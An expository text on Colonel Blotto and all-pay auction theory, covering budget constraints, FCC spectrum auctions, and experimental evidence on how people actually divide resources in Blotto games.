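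Open rounds remove the main reason for randomising, since a bidder who can respond doesn't need to guess, but they don't remove the exposure problem. In the chopstick example, suppose a bidder holds the highest bid on one object at 0.9 and has no other. Stopping would lose 0.9. Buying a second object for 1.5 would bring the total to 2.4 for a pair worth 2, reducing the loss to 0.4, so the bidder carries on. The other bidder may face the same choice. The exposure problem arises only if the rules commit bidders to buying single objects when they fail to get the set they want.

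When only winners pay, a bidder's total bids can exceed the budget, whereas a Blotto player can never commit more units than the budget contains. A bidder with 100 to spend on ten objects can bid 20 on each, but would overspend by winning six or more. Bidding in rounds reduces this risk, because the bidder can drop out of some auctions after seeing the prices in others.

Limited budgets can also change how a seller should organise the sale. Benoît and Krishna (1999), in *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders*, studied two objects whose values all the bidders know and agree on. A seller who offers them one after the other always does best to sell the more valuable one first. Selling them in sequence also brings in more than the FCC's simultaneous auction when the objects differ greatly in value or are worth much more together. Money spent on the first object cannot be spent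 on the second, so the first sale changes the competition in the next.

All these models assume that bidders know one another's values, but real bidders rarely do. Bids can still be unpredictable when values are secret. Suppose two bidders enter a single all-pay auction, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 40. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids v²/80, which is 5 for a value of 20 and 20 for a value of 40. Neither bidder randomises, but neither can predict the other's bid without knowing the other's value. The exact odds in the earlier models do depend on this knowledge, because the equilibrium for 40 against 20 requires B to know that A's value is 40, and in Blotto each λ depends on both budgets. A carrier that worked out its bids from a wrong guess about a rival's finances could do badly.

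Newer auctions have moved further from holding a separate contest for each object. In 2016 and 2017, the FCC ran an auction to transfer frequencies from television broadcasters to mobile carriers. According to *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (2026), the first stage determined how many blocks of frequencies each bidder won, and the second determined which blocks. This split makes sense if carriers care more about the number of blocks than about which ones they get. The second stage used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each winner only for what the other bidders lose because of its bid. In the area around DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin, T-Mobile bid $3.5 million for three particular blocks, won them, and paid nothing extra.

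The seller and a rival carrier, Dish, could have done better by making a deal. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* calls an outcome stable if no group that includes the seller could gain from such a deal. Ruling out this one would have taken payments of only about $237,000. The zero follows from properties that make the mechanism attractive in other ways, so it was not a mistake by the FCC. In a Blotto game, by contrast, what a player gives up on a battlefield depends only on that player's own choice.

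The price on each unit of budget, λ, carries over better to real auctions. Suppose an advertiser has a daily budget for thousands of online advertising slots, and each slot goes to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. If the budget would otherwise run out, the advertiser should bid the same fraction of each slot's value, 1/(1 + λ), set just low enough to make the budget last. The advertiser can find this fraction without solving a Blotto game, by adjusting it during the day according to how fast the money is being spent.

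Auctions with budgets can still give poor results by some measures. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) examines all-pay auctions in which a budget limits only average spending, as in the General Lotto game. In one example, the first bidder has a high value, such as 100, but can spend only 0.5 on average, while the second has a value of 1 and no spending limit. The first bids uniformly between 0 and 1, the second stays out 99 per cent of the time, and the first wins 99.5 per cent of the time. This is the equilibrium that Hillman and Riley found.

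The measure in the title, liquid welfare, counts a bidder's average gain only up to the amount that the bidder can pay. The outcome scores 0.505 on this measure. Giving the object to the first bidder one time in 200, and to the second bidder the rest of the time, would score 1.495, almost three times as much. The ratio approaches 3 as the first bidder's value rises. This also applies to simultaneous all-pay auctions, since a single auction is a special case. But the alternative nearly always gives the object to the second bidder, who values it a hundredth as much. Liquid welfare is a sensible measure for a seller who cares about what bidders can pay, but a poor one for a government that wants licences to go to the carriers who will make the best use of them.

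## How people actually play

Blotto theory predicts what share of the value each side should win on average and how often it should send each amount to a battlefield. Under the theory, players should also avoid any habit that an opponent could learn. In experiments, average winnings often come close to the predictions, but the amounts people send usually don't follow the predicted frequencies. How much people repeat themselves depends on whom they are playing.

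### Unequal budgets in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) paired 128 students at Purdue University. One player in each pair had 200 tokens to divide among eight equal battlefields, and the other had 120. Everyone played 15 rounds under the winner-takes-battlefield rule and 15 under the lottery rule. Average earnings were about $25.

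In Roberson's solution for these budgets, the stronger player should send each battlefield a random number of tokens, with every amount from 0 to 50 equally likely. The weaker player should leave each battlefield empty with probability 0.4 and otherwise choose an amount in the same way. Under the lottery rule, both players should divide their tokens evenly, with the stronger player sending 25 to each battlefield and the weaker player 15.

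| | Weaker player's share, predicted | Weaker player's share, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger force wins | 30% | 29% |
| Lottery | 37.5% | 36% |

The close match under the first rule is weaker evidence than it looks. As with equal budgets, almost any allocation does equally well against an opponent who randomises as the theory prescribes, so the shares can match the prediction even if one side plays quite differently from the theory. The shares could still have missed the prediction if, for example, the stronger player had always sent 25 tokens to every battlefield, because an opponent could then have won half the battlefields by putting 26 tokens on each of four.

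The amounts players put on each battlefield partly fit the theory. As it predicts, almost nobody put more than 50 tokens on a battlefield, weaker players often left some battlefields empty, and stronger players usually sent something everywhere. But both groups chose very small and moderately large amounts more often than predicted. The stronger players' amounts also varied too little, with a standard deviation of 11 to 12 tokens, compared with 14.4 for a uniform draw.

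The lottery rule is easier in principle, because the best plan is fixed. Yet the stronger players chose exactly 25, their best choice, only 45 per cent of the time in the first five rounds and 43 per cent in the last five. The weaker players chose exactly 15, their best choice, about a third of the time. Luck may be part of the reason, since a player who loses a battlefield by chance may then change a good plan. Duffy and Matros (2017) also used the lottery rule, and compared players who wanted total value with players who wanted a majority. Their results support the different predictions for the two aims.

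Avrahami and Kareev (2009), in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, asked whether weaker players know that they should give up some battlefields. They concluded from an experiment with 144 people that players do adjust their allocations to their relative strength. Players met the same opponent eight times in a row. In each round, one of each player's battlefields was picked at random, and the player whose battlefield held more troops won.

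Players with equal numbers of troops followed the theory less closely. With 24 troops each and eight battlefields, they should have used every number from 0 to 6 about equally often, but most stayed between 2 and 4, and many put 3 everywhere. An opponent who expected 3 everywhere could put 4 on six battlefields and win three rounds out of four.

Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues then used battlefields that differed in how likely they were to count (*Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions*, 2014). According to Montero and colleagues, average wins again reflected the players' relative strength, and players tended to send more to the more valuable battlefields.

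### Repeating a choice

Chowdhury and colleagues also varied whether players kept the same opponent. Stronger players left the amount on a given battlefield unchanged 52 per cent of the time when the computer drew new pairs every round, but only 18 per cent with a fixed opponent. For weaker players, the figures were 36 and 24 per cent.

If players drew afresh at the optimal odds each round, a stronger player would repeat an amount about 1 per cent of the time. A weaker player would do so about 16 per cent of the time, mostly by leaving the same battlefield empty twice. Compared with these rates, weaker players with a fixed opponent were therefore fairly close, and stronger players were well above.

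When their opponents changed, players were also more likely to repeat an amount that had just won, which the researchers call the "hot box" effect. The effect disappeared when the opponent stayed the same.

Repeating the same amounts isn't clearly a mistake against strangers, who haven't seen the earlier rounds. Chowdhury and colleagues found that it had no effect on winnings when players faced strangers. Against a fixed opponent, players who changed their amounts more from round to round earned more, up to a point. People therefore seem to vary their play more when being predictable lowers their winnings.

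### A tournament with 6,500 players

The largest test, reported in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012), took place online. Each player chose once how to divide 120 troops among six battlefields, and a computer matched that allocation against every other player's in the tournament. A tied battlefield counted as lost for both sides. The players were 4,605 students of game theory in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. There was no prize money, but the organisers announced the names of the top three.

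About 11 per cent of each group put 20 troops on each of the six battlefields. This won an average of 2.33 battlefields among the students and 2.09 among the readers. Another 11 to 13 per cent put 30 troops on each of four battlefields and none on the other two, which won an average of about 2.9.

The same allocation won in both groups:

(2, 31, 31, 31, 23, 2).

This allocation won an average of 3.83 battlefields among the students and 3.77 among the readers. It beats an even split on four battlefields and (30, 30, 30, 30, 0, 0) on five. The reader who submitted it expected others to put one troop or none on some battlefields, so two would be enough to win there, and chose 31s to beat the 30s. The reader also guessed correctly that people would neglect the battlefields at the edges. Students left the first battlefield empty 19 per cent of the time and the last 22 per cent, against 11 per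 cent for the two in the middle.

The allocation won because it suited this group of players, but someone who expected it could have beaten it on five battlefields by playing (3, 26, 32, 32, 24, 3).

Arad and Rubinstein think that many players reasoned about features of an allocation, such as how many battlefields to reinforce with more than 20 troops, because there are more than 200 million possible allocations. A player may start from the even split and see that 24 troops on each of five battlefields beats it, and then that 30 troops on each of four beats that. Moving to three battlefields is not clearly an improvement, because it loses too many battlefields against less sophisticated players.

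The table shows the students' results.

| Battlefields reinforced | Share of students | Average score | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.24 | 113 seconds |
| 5 | 8% | 3.15 | 182 seconds |
| 4 | 26% | 3.08 | 192 seconds |
| 3 | 22% | 2.95 | 189 seconds |
| 2 | 19% | 2.59 | 163 seconds |
| 1 | 12% | 1.73 | 149 seconds |

Players may reason about the last digit in the same way. They might first think of a round number such as 30, then of 31, which beats it, and then of 32, which beats 31. Of the amounts the students chose, 62 per cent ended in 0, 10 per cent in 1 and 3 per cent in 2. Students who used only multiples of ten took a median of 137 seconds, while those who used amounts ending in 1 or 2 took a median of 214.

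The newspaper readers had also played a simpler game, which gives a separate check. Each of two players asks for between 91 and 100 shekels and receives that amount, plus another 100 if the request is exactly one shekel less than the other player's. Asking for 99, 98 or 97 suggests one, two or three steps of reasoning. Of the readers whose Blotto allocations showed such steps in both features, 59 per cent asked for 97 to 99. Among readers who reinforced fewer than three battlefields and used no amounts ending in 1 or 2, only 39 per cent did. Choices in the two games are therefore related, but only loosely, and careful people may do better at both.

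### The equilibrium of the tournament game

When Arad and Rubinstein published their results, they knew of no equilibrium analysis for their tie rule. Their game is not constant-sum, because ties can leave the two players with a combined total of fewer than the six battlefields they always share in the standard game. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* found that the pairing method for equal budgets still gives an equilibrium. This method splits 40 troops at random within each of three pairs of battlefields, which makes every number from 0 to 40 equally likely on each battlefield.

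Against this strategy, x troops win a battlefield with probability x/41 as long as x is at most 40, so 120 troops win at most

120/41 ≈ 2.93 battlefields on average.

A 41st troop guarantees winning the battlefield, but it raises the chance of winning by only 1/41, the same as it would have added on another battlefield. The strategy remains an equilibrium whatever a tie is worth, from nothing up to a full battlefield for each player, but the tie rule does change the payoffs. If one player uses only odd numbers and the other only even ones, there are no ties and each averages three battlefields. Different equilibria can therefore have different payoffs, unlike in the standard game.

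It is hard to judge a single player's choice, because any allocation with at most 40 troops on each battlefield belongs to some equilibrium, including both the even split and the winning allocation. Only a few choices are clearly wrong. A player who places troops on just one or two battlefields can never win more than two, and the 4.7 per cent of students who sent all 120 troops to a single battlefield made this mistake.

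The players as a group are easier to judge. In a symmetric equilibrium, no allocation can average more than three battlefields, because two identical players can't win more than six between them. The winning allocation averaged 3.83, so the students were far from equilibrium. (Arad and Rubinstein's later work shows that the equilibrium of a very large tournament is close to that of the two-player game.)

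*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* also simulated learning, with each side repeatedly choosing the best reply to everything the other had played so far. If the order of the battlefields is ignored, the even split was the most common allocation after 50 million rounds. Eight of the nine most popular choices in the tournament were among the 30 most common in the simulation, and the exception was sending all troops to one battlefield. The allocation that won the tournament ranked 272nd. The rankings are therefore related, but real players used the popular allocations far more often than they would in equilibrium.

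### One large battlefield

Montero and colleagues had 148 students at the University of Nottingham play a majority game for 45 rounds against the same opponent, with 120 tokens per round. The winner of each round received £0.50 and the loser nothing.

The game had three versions, one with three equal battlefields and two with one large battlefield and either three or four small ones. In equilibrium, players should rarely follow the natural plan of putting tokens only on a set of battlefields just big enough to win, such as (80, 40, 0, 0), because losing any one of them can lose the game.

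| Values of the battlefields | Large battlefield's share of tokens: equilibrium | Large battlefield's share: observed | Just enough battlefields to win: equilibrium | Just enough to win: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 35% | 7% | 42% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 42% | 6% | 32% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 58% | 49% | 8% | 31% |

In the first row, the "large" battlefield is just the one listed first on the screen. Montero and colleagues calculated the 58 per cent in the last row, which is slightly above the figure Young had reported. With four battlefields, the students gave the large one little more than the 40 per cent that its value alone would justify. With five, they clearly gave it extra weight, but less than they should have.

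Students became more likely to spread their tokens over every battlefield as the session went on. With three battlefields, the most common choice was to put 60 tokens on each of two. Some students had clearly worked out how to beat this plan. The combination (61, 58, 1) wins two rounds out of three against a player who chooses the two battlefields at random, and students used it 6.5 per cent of the time.

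Montero and colleagues also calculated how often the best single reply would beat the mixture of allocations that the students played. It would win about two thirds of the time in all three games, whereas no reply would win more than half the time against equilibrium play. A player who chose at random among the most natural plans would lose to the best reply 67 per cent of the time with three battlefields and 80 per cent of the time with five. The students therefore coped with the added complexity better than this simple rule would have.

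As in the Purdue experiment, players who changed their allocations more between rounds won more often. Over 45 rounds, the two players' win totals differed by 6.8 on average, compared with the 5.4 expected from luck alone if every round had been an even contest.

### Friends and strangers online

*Colonel Blotto On Facebook*, a 2012 study by Kohli, Bachrach and colleagues, let people play for fun and a place in the rankings. Each player divided 100 troops among five battlefields, and whoever won more battlefields won the game. Players could challenge a Facebook friend, a stranger whose name and past results they could see, or an opponent they knew nothing about.

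People who responded to a challenge won more often than those who issued it, and challengers did better against friends than against strangers. Users with fewer Facebook friends played more games and won more often. These patterns are hard to interpret because players chose their own opponents, and challengers may have picked the friends who looked easiest to beat. People with few friends may have won more often because they had more practice.

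Round numbers were less common than in Arad and Rubinstein's tournament. About 34 per cent of amounts ended in 0, and 13 per cent ended in 3. The 3s probably come partly from plans that split 100 troops three ways, so the final digits aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier tournament.

### Why people depart from the odds

The theory is most accurate about averages and least accurate about how often players choose each amount. As it predicts, weaker players give up some battlefields and do better under the lottery rule than when the larger force always wins. They also win about as much as predicted when budgets are unequal. But players favour round numbers and choose middling or extreme amounts too often. In majority games, they put too few tokens on the large battlefield and compete on too few battlefields overall.

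Researchers disagree about how much weight to give each result. Chowdhury and colleagues were impressed that people new to the game behaved consistently with equilibrium within an hour. But this finding describes the players as a group, and the researchers acknowledge that individual choices may look quite different.

Limited reasoning explains many of the departures, especially when people play only once. Arad and Rubinstein admit, however, that under their account the researcher still has to decide which features players think about, where they start and what counts as a good reply. *Multi-Dimensional Reasoning in Competitive Resource Allocation Games* looks for a common procedure of this kind across several games, which would make the account easier to test.

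Experience improves play to a limited extent. In the Nottingham experiment, players used fewer round numbers and covered more battlefields over time, but the best reply to their play in the last 15 rounds still won about two thirds of the time.

Some departures from equilibrium may also be sensible. A player who expects opponents to choose round numbers can do better by exploiting that habit than by playing the equilibrium odds. In the Nottingham game with four battlefields, students put less on the large one than they would in equilibrium, but those who put more there were, if anything, slightly less likely to win. Arad and Rubinstein's tournament rewarded only the top few places, which encouraged bold guesses about how others would play.

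If an opponent already chooses allocations with the right odds, almost any allocation does equally well against them on average, so players who care about total value also have little reason to learn those odds.
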